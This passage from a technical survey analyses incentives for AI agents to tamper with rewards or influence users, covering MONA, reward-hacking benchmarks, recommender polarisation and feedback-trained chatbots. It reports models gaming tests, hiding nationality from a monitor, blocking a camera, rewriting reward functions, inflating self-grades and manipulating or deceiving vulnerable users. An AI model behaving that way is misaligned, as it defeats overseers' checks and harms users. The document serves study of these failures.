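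An agent that anticipates this expects $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ from the detour. It takes the detour because walking past the user would lead it to collect a diamond, worth −1 under the current function. Let $X$ be the later reward function and let walking past the user be the baseline. If $X$ is frozen at "corrected", the best the agent can get is −1, so the loss from frozen influence is $0.9 - (-1) = 1.9$. The value of control is only 0.1, the amount the detour subtracts from what the agent gets. The remedy removes the agent's reason to install a more generous reward function but leaves it a strong reason to protect the existing one from correction.

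The agent can instead plan as though its current reward function would guide all its later actions. It then expects to collect a rock on either route, worth 1 if it walks past the user and 0.9 if it takes the detour. It walks past, the user corrects the reward function, and the agent collects a diamond. The agent doesn't use the later reward function in its calculation, so all three measures are zero.

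Everitt and colleagues call the two designs "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring" (TI stands for time-inconsistency). In their grid, the TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks, while the TI-ignoring agent gathers diamonds as intended. The choice between them depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. They suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring, and that some variants of SARSA, a similar algorithm, may be naturally TI-considering.

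For a TI-considering agent, we also have to assume that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent might alter the reward function just to learn from the user's reaction. Under this assumption and the two about privacy and states, the agent's only possible reason to influence the reward function is to preserve it.

A different remedy is to score the future with the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. This turns the frozen response used to calculate the loss into a training objective. Because the agent's actual behaviour can't change what would have happened under the safe policy, the agent gains nothing by corrupting the function. It may still have an incentive to find out what that function would have been, and could do so in unwelcome ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user.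 It may also ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

All of these methods address only function tampering. If $X$ is a faulty GPS signal, the current reward function still takes that signal as input and still returns $M$. The arrow from $X$ to $U$ and the numbers in the table stay the same.

For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A car that has falsified its own GPS signal can still believe that it is far from its destination, and it would then receive no reward. The proposal requires a reward function that can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and observations that sometimes reveal whether the task is getting done. The agent must also have no reason to corrupt the predictive model that produces its beliefs. Everitt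 and colleagues ensure this by making the agent TI-ignoring about that model too.

Even if the designers combine these remedies, they still have to write a good reward function. An agent with no incentive to tamper will collect rocks if its reward function rewards collecting rocks and nobody corrects the function.

### MONA: leaving later rewards out of the objective

The one-step training method in *MONA* removes the incentive for a different kind of tampering, in which the agent sets up the tampering at one step and gets the reward at a later one. The utility of an action consists only of the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so no path through a later state reaches a utility node.

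The absence of that path proves the half of the theorem about MONA agents. The other half is that an ordinary agent *has* a control incentive on every later state, but the graphical criterion used in the proof shows only that the diagram *admits* one. The paper informally explains a control incentive as meaning that the agent could get more utility by controlling a variable directly, but this describes value of control.

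If the altered channel in the tampering model starts delivering reward only at the next step, MONA removes $M$ from the utility of the present action. The agent then works instead of tampering, as long as the overseer does not approve of tampering. If the channel delivers reward immediately, the arrow from $X$ to $U$ remains and MONA doesn't help.

*MONA* compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover, so the agent can make the coding easier by writing trivial tests.

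The researchers trained on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to exploit the gap. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote functions that returned a constant. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

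In the second experiment, the model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it on the basis of the summary alone. A monitor penalises summaries that mention the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the "correct" decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most

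$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0.4.$$

An agent that passes nationality through the summary undetected can average 1. If the summary were frozen at a neutral version, a perfect agent would average $0.4$, a loss of $0.6$.

The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 and the MONA agent about 0.4. Monitor penalties were below 0.002 for both, so the monitor could not distinguish them. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. Only the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, which shows that nationality was affecting its decisions and not the MONA agent's. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances in a more negative tone for applicants of one nationality.

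The third experiment is closest to the tampering model. On a small grid, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, for at most 50 steps. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The agent then earns a second reward of 1 and loses at most 0.5 for the extra steps. An ordinary agent with time to do this would therefore lose at least 0.5 if the camera's view were frozen.

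The fully myopic MONA agent pushed in a single box, as the designers intended, while agents that planned further ahead blocked the camera. The researchers also used translucent boxes to vary whether blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes. The more boxes it took, the further ahead an agent could plan without learning to block the camera. In another test, they started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA made the agent unlearn it. MONA therefore changes what training reinforces, as the diagram predicts, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering that it can block the camera.

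The result depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan experiment, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to influence that model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. Approval that depends on an action's consequences restores the path that MONA was supposed to remove.

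### Experiments that vary the payoff or the ease of cheating

The tampering model makes predictions that experiments can check. Write $p$ for the probability that honest work succeeds and $c$ for the cost of an attempt to cheat. Cheating then has an advantage of

$$qM - c - p.$$

Tampering should become more common as the task gets harder, and less common as cheating becomes less reliable or takes more effort. Most experiments on language models concern reward hacking in general, including reading a hidden answer, rather than reward tampering specifically. The agent makes the same kind of comparison in both cases.

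In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in text-based games and automatically recorded whether five language models took them. They made Wordle harder by reducing the guesses from six to two, and the Tower of Hanoi harder by increasing the disks from three to seven. Most of the models cheated more as the games got harder, which fits a fall in $p$.

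They also varied how hard the Wordle solution was to find. At the easiest level, the prompt told the model where the solution file was. At the hardest level, the file was encrypted and hidden among many others. Cheating fell steadily as the solution became harder to access. Two of the models always cheated when told where the file was, and never did at any harder level.

Higher stakes made little difference. Roth and colleagues told the models that they would receive rewards and punishments, or that another model would replace them if they failed. Claude and Gemini cheated less under this pressure. In the tampering model, raising the stakes multiplies the payoffs from honest and dishonest wins by the same factor, so it does not change which is better. The finding is consistent with this result, but it is also consistent with such threats having no effect on the models.

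Forbidding cheating reduced it in all five models but did not eliminate it. An agent whose only goal was to win would have ignored the instruction, so these models were not simply maximising their chance of winning. On the full benchmark of 21 games, average cheating rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Those models faced the same games and planted opportunities to cheat, so a calculation based on the environment alone would miss much of the variation between them.

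*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found the same pattern in agents that use software tools. Agents cheated more on tasks that were harder or had more steps, and some models that never cheated on standard tasks did so on harder versions. Simple changes that made the environments more secure reduced cheating from about 6.5% to 0.8% without making the agents less successful at the tasks.

Instructions had a weaker effect in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking, and a prompt that stressed valid results reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so we can't use their figures to compare security and instructions directly. Still, removing a shortcut should be more reliable than prompting against it, because an agent can disregard a prompt.

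Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, removed the link between cheating and reward. ("Wireheading" means tampering with one's own reward.) They first prove a result for the extreme case in which tampering always works and gives the maximum reward of 1, while honest actions yield at most some amount $r$ below 1. Tampering then yields at least $1 - r$ more reward than any honest action. The tampering model gives the same advantage for $q=1$, $M=1$ and $p=r$.

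They then trained two small language models to do a task and grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality. On summarisation, where accuracy was low, self-grades exceeded actual quality by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. About 0.37 of the 0.92 therefore came from the link to reward. The other 0.55 was overconfidence, which remained even when inflating the grade did not raise the reward.

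Inflation was much smaller when the models classified film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed payoff from cheating looks more attractive when the task is ambiguous. Mistral-7B still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. A language model that grades itself can work and tamper at the same time, whereas the agent in the tampering model must choose between them.

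There is less evidence that language models will rewrite their own reward function. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their reward function without being trained to, though in fewer than 1% of trials. Further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour. The review treats this as a weak positive signal, partly because ordinary training may never produce such a sequence of tasks.

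The most direct test of what an agent gives up to tamper uses a much simpler agent, whose optimal behaviour can also be calculated. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides a reward for reaching the goal, the agents received an internal reward for satisfying three "needs": seeing something new, grasping an object and opening a door. Some agents also had a button that reset the three needs at once. Pressing it is input tampering because it changes the state that the reward function takes as input, but not the function itself.

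The internal reward cannot exceed 0.75 per episode, however often the agent presses the button. On a simplified version of the grid, Metoyer calculated that an optimal agent would press it once at the start and then still solve the task. With slowly growing needs, access to the button raised the optimal value by only 0.012, which is the loss from frozen influence if the baseline is never to press. The optimal agent would stop pressing the button if the penalty per press were above 0.0114.

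Metoyer then trained 20 agents at each of several prices, using a standard learning algorithm called PPO.

| Price per press | Agents that learned the task | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |
| No button | 20 of 20 | – |

The agents' behavior changed between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1, an interval that contains the calculated threshold. The calculation therefore indicated well what penalty would discourage tampering, but not how the trained agents would behave below it. When pressing the button carries no penalty, an optimal agent gains 0.012 and still reaches the goal, but 19 of the 20 trained agents failed to learn the task.

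Those agents were not pursuing reward effectively. In a replay, agents with a free button earned a total of about 0.7 per episode, less than half the 1.46 or more available from solving the task. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and at the slow growth rate they pressed the button less often than a random policy would. Metoyer concludes that the button kept the agents from learning the task, which is a safer description than saying they learned to tamper.

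*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar collapse with a different internal reward. All 20 agents solved the task when there was no reset button, but only 4 of 20 solved it when there was one. An incentive can therefore ruin training even if an optimal agent would gain almost nothing by acting on it.

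## Worked example: a recommender that can change its users' opinions

A content recommender can gain by changing its users' opinions, whereas the agents in the previous section gained by interfering with the process that computes their reward. Designers know what an intact reward channel looks like, but nobody can say which opinions a user ought to have, and people change their minds for many reasons unrelated to a recommender. Farquhar and colleagues add that it may be unethical even to rank opinions as better or worse, so designers cannot simply reward the system for producing the right ones.

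### What the diagram allows

In Everitt and colleagues' content recommendation diagram, the system sees a model of the user's original opinions and chooses which posts to show. The original opinions and the posts shape the user's influenced opinions. The posts and the influenced opinions determine the clicks, which are the system's utility.

Every node except the decision admits positive value of control. For example, the system could benefit from a more accurate model of the user's original opinions. Only the influenced opinions and the clicks admit an instrumental control incentive (ICI).

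Everitt and colleagues suggest that the system could raise its click rate with posts that stir up strong emotions, because emotional users may be easier to predict. Carey and colleagues connect the diagram to a similar warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a learning system can get more reward by making people more predictable. How much more depends on numbers that are not in the diagram.

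### When polarised users click more

Suppose the system chooses between a neutral post and a polarising one. After a neutral post 10% of users are polarised, and after a polarising post 70% are. The rest are moderate. The probability of a click depends on both the post and the user's opinion:

| | Moderate user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral post | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Polarising post | 0.4 | 0.9 |

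A neutral post brings $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.51$ clicks per user on average, and a polarising post brings $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.75$. The recommender therefore shows polarising posts, and $V^* = 0.75$.

With full control over opinion, the recommender would polarise everybody and still show polarising posts, which would yield 0.9. The value of control is therefore $0.9 - 0.75 = 0.15$. The best rule for setting opinion is a constant, so the value of do is also 0.15.

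The indirect effect is the change in clicks when the recommender keeps showing polarising posts but opinions respond as they would to neutral ones. Clicks fall to $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, so the effect is $0.45 - 0.75 = -0.30$. If opinions stay frozen at that response and the recommender can adapt, it switches to neutral posts and gets 0.51 clicks. The loss from frozen influence is therefore $0.75 - 0.51 = 0.24$. Full control would add 0.39 clicks compared with frozen influence, and the recommender already gets 0.24 of these, or about 62%.

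Carey's two tests for intent give different answers for this recommender. By the first, it does not show polarising posts in order to polarise people, because it would still prefer those posts if its users were going to become just as polarised anyway. Neutral posts would then bring only $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.57$ clicks per user. By the subtractive test it does, because without their effect on opinion polarising posts would bring 0.45, less than the 0.51 from neutral posts. The results differ because polarising posts and polarised users together raise clicks by more than the sum of their separate effects. Whichever test is right, the loss from frozen influence is 0.24 clicks per user, since the recommender would choose neutral posts if it could not influence opinion.

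### Influence that depends on who the user is

In that model, the recommender did best by polarising every user, so hard and soft interventions had the same value. The values differ when only some users are worth polarising.

Suppose half of users enjoy arguments and half dislike them. A polarised user clicks with probability 0.9 if they enjoy arguments and 0.2 if they dislike them. Moderate users of both types click with probability 0.5. The posts polarise people at the same rates as before, and they now affect clicks only through opinion. The graph has an arrow from type to opinion to allow for original opinions shaping later ones, but for now both types are equally easy to polarise.

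If the recommender cannot observe a user's type, a polarised user produces $(0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55$ clicks on average, slightly more than the 0.5 from a moderate user. Polarising posts produce an average of $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.55 = 0.535$ clicks and neutral posts produce 0.505, so the recommender shows everybody polarising posts. Fixing every user's opinion at "polarised" would raise the average only to 0.55. Polarising the users who enjoy arguments and keeping the others moderate would raise it to $(0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7$.

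If the recommender can see the type, it shows polarising posts only to people who enjoy arguments. They click with probability $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.78$. The others see neutral posts and click with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.47$. The average is 0.625.

| | Type unseen | Type observed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | 0.535 | 0.625 |
| Value of do (hard) | 0.015 | −0.075 |
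| Value of control (soft) | 0.165 | 0.075 |
| Loss from frozen influence, neutral baseline | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Loss plus value of control | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Users polarised | 70% | 40% |

When the type is unseen, the value of control is eleven times the value of do. Almost all of the value of control comes from targeting, which means influencing different users differently. An analyst who considered only hard interventions would therefore conclude that controlling opinions was nearly worthless to this recommender. When the type is observed, the value of do is negative, because giving all users the same opinion would undo the targeting that the recommender already does.

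Data about users lets the recommender use influence that would otherwise remain potential. When the recommender sees the type, the value of control falls by 0.09 clicks per user, and the loss from frozen influence rises by the same amount, to four times its previous value. Their sum stays at 0.195. The data has no other use in this model, because if opinions were frozen at their response to neutral posts, the recommender would get 0.505 whether or not it knew the type.

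The share of polarised users falls from 70% to 40% at the same time, because the recommender stops polarising people who dislike arguments. A platform that monitored only average polarisation would see an improvement just as the incentive to polarise the remaining users became four times as strong.

Targeting also makes small groups worth influencing. Let $s$ be the share of users who enjoy arguments. A recommender that cannot tell the types apart shows polarising posts only if the average polarised user clicks more than a moderate one:

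$$0.9s + 0.2(1-s) > 0.5,$$

which requires $s$ to be above 3/7, or about 43%. A recommender that can tell them apart polarises the users who enjoy arguments however few they are, and its loss from frozen influence is $0.24s$. If they are 2% of users, the average loss is only 0.0048 clicks, but it is 0.24 for each user in the group. An average over all users can therefore hide a strong incentive to influence a few of them.

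The soft value also depends on the arrow from type to opinion. Without this arrow, a rule for opinion could not depend on type, and the value of control with unobserved types would fall from 0.165 to 0.015. With observed types, the value would stay at 0.075, because the rule could make opinion follow the post and the recommender could choose the post to suit the type.

### Rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones

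Carey and colleagues proposed a redesign in 2020 that Everitt and colleagues developed further in 2021. The system is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. Influenced opinions then have no path to the utility, so the graph rules out an ICI on them. The system still has an ICI on the predicted clicks, which favors showing posts that people like.

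Suppose every user in the polarisation model starts out moderate. The predicted click rates are then 0.5 for a neutral post and 0.4 for a polarising one, so the redesigned recommender shows neutral posts. The share of polarised users falls from 70% to 10%, and real clicks per user fall from 0.75 to 0.51, a loss of 0.24. Freezing an agent's influence on opinion at the neutral baseline causes the same loss, because the agent then makes the same choice as the redesigned system.

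The right predictions are hard to get because ordinary click records come from users whose opinions the posts have already changed. A model trained on the original recommender's records would predict 0.51 for neutral posts and 0.75 for polarising ones, so the redesigned system would behave exactly like the old one. Its diagram would have no path through opinion, but the predictions would already include that path's effect.

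Even partly contaminated data can be enough. If a share $q$ of the users in the data were polarised when they saw a post, the predicted rates would be

$$0.5 + 0.1q \text{ for a neutral post}, \qquad 0.4 + 0.5q \text{ for a polarising post}.$$

The polarising post wins as soon as $q$ exceeds 25%. At 30%, for example, the predictions are 0.53 and 0.55.

Carey and colleagues suggest using a prediction model that treats posts as independent, or training one on data in which each user sees a single post. Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone. This helps if opinions shift gradually over a long feed, because the first click then mostly reflects the opinions a user arrived with. But it leaves very little usable data per user, and it fails if a single post can change someone's mind before they click.

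In the 2024 thesis, Carey restates the objective as the clicks a user would give if they had been viewing inert posts, which do not change anyone's preferences. Nobody can observe these clicks, because real users respond with the preferences they actually have. Carey points to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which infers hidden preferences from gradual shifts in behaviour over long interactions. It learns how preferences change and uses this to estimate, before deployment, what shifts a recommender would cause. It also defines a set of "safe shifts" and penalises a recommender for departing from them. In simulations, the penalised systems stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than the unpenalised ones. The method has to assume how preferences produce choices, and there is no direct record of people's preferences to check that assumption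 against.

### Influence without an incentive

The redesigned recommender can still change users' opinions even when its predictions are accurate. Suppose polarising posts are also better written, so that a moderate user clicks on them with probability 0.55 instead of 0.4. The recommender correctly predicts click probabilities of 0.55 for polarising posts and 0.5 for neutral ones, so it shows polarising posts, and 70% of users become polarised.

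The recommender polarises its users as a side effect of showing them posts they already like. Every measure of its incentive to influence their opinions is nevertheless zero, because its utility is now the predicted number of clicks, which does not depend on influenced opinions.

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised this problem as an objection to the redesign. Farquhar and colleagues summarise the objection as saying that an agent may systematically influence a variable without any incentive to do so if that variable and the utility carry information about each other. Armstrong and Gorman were particularly concerned about what the agent can learn from data. If polarising posts polarised every reader, for example, the data would contain no record of how a moderate user responds to one. The data would then fit two models equally well, one in which polarised opinions cause the extra clicks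 and one in which the posts themselves do. If the system learned the second model, replacing influenced opinions with the original ones would not change the prediction, and the system would go on polarising people.

The researchers who proposed the redesign agreed that an agent can still influence a variable even when it has no control incentive on it. They replied that control incentives identify an agent's instrumental goals, and they added "instrumental" to the name to distinguish these goals from side effects. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than the reply suggested, because an agent could learn to behave as though it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Carey and colleagues had similarly warned in the original proposal that removing an incentive on one variable helps only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it.

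The reply supports the definition, but the redesign still does not guarantee safety. The objection is correct about what happens to users, and the polarisation model shows that this can happen even when the recommender's predictions are correct. However, removing the incentive does ensure that the redesigned recommender will never show users a post they like less in order to change their opinions and collect more clicks later.

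Farquhar and colleagues therefore require a further condition called stability. A variable is stable if actions that do not aim to influence it are unlikely to have bad effects on it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. Stability is much harder to prove than instability, which a single example of harm is enough to show. In their own example of instability, which resembles the better-written posts, the content that most interests a user may also radicalise them.

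### Measuring and penalising the side effect

Carey's impact incentive is present when every optimal policy moves a variable more than a chosen distance from its baseline. It covers both deliberate influence and side effects. The graphical test requires only that the decision can affect both the variable and the utility, so the variable need not lie on a path to the utility. The redesigned recommender meets this condition because its posts affect both opinions and predicted clicks.

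In the polarisation model, let the distance be 1 if a user's opinion differs from what it would have been after a neutral post, and 0 otherwise. A neutral post polarises 10% of users, and a polarising post polarises 70%. If the 10% are all among the 70%, polarising posts change the opinions of 60% of users. If none of them are, the figure is 80%, because polarising posts also leave moderate the 10% whom a neutral post would have polarised. Each type of post polarises the same share of users in both cases, so no experiment can distinguish them. Carey notes that this problem can be avoided by comparing the distribution of opinions under the two policies, which experiments can measure, instead of comparing each user's opinion with a hypothetical one.

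Designers can also subtract a penalty for such changes from the utility. Take the first case, in which 60% of opinions change, and let the penalty be $\lambda$ clicks per changed user. With the better-written posts, the redesigned recommender switches to neutral ones if

$$0.55 - 0.6\lambda < 0.5,$$

which requires a penalty of just over 0.08. A recommender that earned real clicks would get 0.795 from those posts and 0.51 from neutral ones, so it would need a penalty above 0.475. The redesign does not prevent the side effect, but it makes it much cheaper to discourage.

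Carey points out that the penalty gives the agent an ICI on opinion again, because it now gains by keeping opinions close to the baseline. Whether this is desirable depends on what the designers want. If they only object to manipulation by the system, they can remove the incentive and let people discover new interests on their own. If they are worried that other people are using the platform to radicalise users, they may want the recommender to counteract this, which requires an incentive to influence opinions.

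Whether the same physical system has an ICI can also depend on which part of it counts as the agent. Carey credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with an example involving Q-learning, a method that learns to estimate the future reward of each action. If the agent is the whole learning system, it has an ICI on the future state of the world. If the agent is only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate, its influence on the future is a side effect. The same question arises for a recommender that maximises predicted clicks if the platform keeps retraining the predictor on real clicks, because the predictions then come to include the benefits of influencing people.

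### Experiments with recommenders

Calculating the size of the incentive for a real platform requires knowing how posts change opinions and how the changed opinions affect clicks. In a simulation, researchers assume both. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, so that later posts matching their new views would get clicks more reliably. This shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find such a strategy when it increases clicks, but not how often the strategy would increase clicks with real people.

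In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, their method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. The simulation also shows that good recommendations can speed up the drift as a side effect, because an accurate recommender shows people the same favourite topics again and again. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' loyalty to the platform separately, as something the system could legitimately build by giving good service. Removing the incentive to change preferences did not noticeably affect how loyalty changed.

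Experiments on real platforms have measured the effect of posts on opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to have a negative view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. The switch had no significant effect on party identification or hostility towards the other party.

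Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change in views. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed, and Gauthier and colleagues give this as part of the explanation. If the baseline freezes opinions at their response to a chronological feed that starts today, users who have spent years with the algorithm keep most of its influence, and the calculated loss is too small. The baseline would have to be a history in which they had never used the algorithm.

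The experiment does not show that X gains engagement *by* changing opinions. The algorithm may attract clicks directly and change opinions as a side effect. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how people with their original opinions respond to the algorithmic feed. The redesign is hard to implement because the same information is missing.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed specific content instead of the whole feed. During the 2024 US election campaign, they gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that left their feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes down some users' feeds and added such posts to other users' feeds. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

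People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with roughly three years of change in American society. Neither treatment significantly affected engagement. The rate at which users marked posts as favourites was 5.46% with more hostile posts and 4.48% in the corresponding control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

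A platform can therefore change how people feel about their opponents without gaining much from it, at least over one week, so the arrow from posts to opinions can be strong while the incentive to use it may be weak. The evidence for a weak incentive is limited, because the study may have been too small to detect a modest change in engagement, and engagement gained by changing opinions could cancel a direct loss, as partly happens in the polarisation model. An exploratory analysis did find that hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, but political posts in general got more than other posts. A system that maximises engagement could still spread hostility as a side effect of promoting political posts.

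*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) gives evidence from a large randomised experiment that a recommender can learn from behaviour it did not induce. A platform ran a temporary content moderation campaign to promote social good. The recommender treated users' responses as information about their interests and adjusted their feeds accordingly. The platform became more engaging, and the effect outlasted the campaign. This matters for the redesign because a prediction model can absorb changes in users' behaviour that the recommender did not aim to cause.

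### Chatbots trained on user feedback

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings is in a similar position to a recommender that learns from clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used four settings: therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. The model had already received safety training and almost always behaved well at first. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme.

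The advice setting is the closest to a recommender that changes opinions. Simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. Those who did had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned not to mention the negative consequences, and many more users went ahead. Here the reward did depend on a change in the user, although Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup was unrealistic.

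In the therapy setting, users already wanted to do something harmful and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Many real users would not do this, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users "gameable", or willing to reward harmful encouragement. The background information about each user contained hints, such as a tendency to depend on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. The two-type model predicts this for an agent that can see the type, because making the gameable group smaller lowers the average gain but not the gain from each member. The result tells us more about targeting than about changing minds, because the therapy conversations lasted a single turn and the users already had the desires that the chatbot encouraged.

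The targeting also made the behaviour hard to detect. With 2% gameable users, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.
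- They had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the problem. The original training had taught the chatbot to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

Language models simulated all the users in these experiments. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give such ratings. They found similar effects in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result is not specific to Llama. They saw no significant increase in harm from training over longer conversations, and suspect this was because their training method became unstable.

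*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) examines part of the same process using posts from two Reddit forums, one where people ask whether they have behaved badly and one for unpopular opinions. It found that emotional context makes language models more sycophantic, so their answers already depend on the user's state. The paper warns that such systems may steer people emotionally to keep them engaged. But a model that has learned to comfort upset people could show the same pattern, whether or not this increases engagement.

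*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models how such answers affect users' beliefs. Its simulated users update their beliefs perfectly rationally, yet a sycophantic chatbot can still make them increasingly confident in something false. Warning users that the chatbot may be sycophantic makes this much rarer but does not eliminate it. Warned users quickly notice when a chatbot agrees with them too often, and they become sceptical. This suggests that a chatbot that gained from their false beliefs would do better to flatter them in moderation.

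*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which can benefit people by giving them good reasons, from manipulation, which exploits their weaknesses or hides its purpose. The loss from frozen influence includes the clicks or ratings an agent gains by changing users' opinions, whether it persuades or manipulates them. The paper also describes how agreeable replies might encourage someone to return and share sensitive details, which a system could then use to steer them towards a hidden objective. It presents this as a mechanism to test, and notes that existing studies do not establish the complete loop.

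## Checking the numbers and comparing designs when the model is uncertain

The models so far are small enough to solve by hand. Larger ones need a program, which can return a plausible number for a different quantity from the one the analyst meant to compute. The result also depends on choices that no program can check, such as which arrows are causal, what units the utility is in and how the situation is divided into variables.

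### Reproducing a calculation in PyCID

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library of the same name. The user lists the arrows, marks the decision and utility nodes, and gives every other node a function or a table of probabilities. The library can then find the optimal policy, compute expected utility with or without a hard intervention, and list the variables that admit each kind of incentive.

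The current version of PyCID is 0.8.2, which GitPedia's *Pycid* dates to September 2023. Some of the code in the 2021 paper no longer runs on it. Fox and colleagues wrote their function arguments in lower case, but version 0.7 and later require them to match the names of the parent nodes exactly, according to the project's page, Causal Incentives' *PyCID*. PyCID also relies on another library, pgmpy. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid* lists an older release that fixed pgmpy at version 0.1.13 because later versions caused bugs, so it is worth recording the versions of both libraries with any result.

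An early release added a function that computes the size of the value of control. Fox and colleagues define this quantity with soft interventions, and two small models are enough to determine whether the installed code follows their definition. The first is the shop whose forecast of demand is right 80% of the time. In the second, demand is low, medium or high with equal probability, and the forecast only indicates whether it will be high. The shop again earns 1 if its stock matches demand. It is right whenever demand is high and half the time otherwise, so $V^* = 2/3$.

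| Convention | Forecast right 80% of the time | Three levels of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Soft intervention | 0.2 | 0 |
| Hard intervention | −0.3 | −1/3 |
| Hard intervention that the agent may decline | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast becomes a decision, and the agent remembers what it saw | 0.2 | 1/3 |

In the second model, no forecast with only two values can do better than 2/3, so a soft intervention gains nothing. An agent that sees the demand when it sets the forecast, and remembers it when it chooses the stock, always chooses the right stock. No two rows of the table are the same, so running a function on both models shows which convention it uses.

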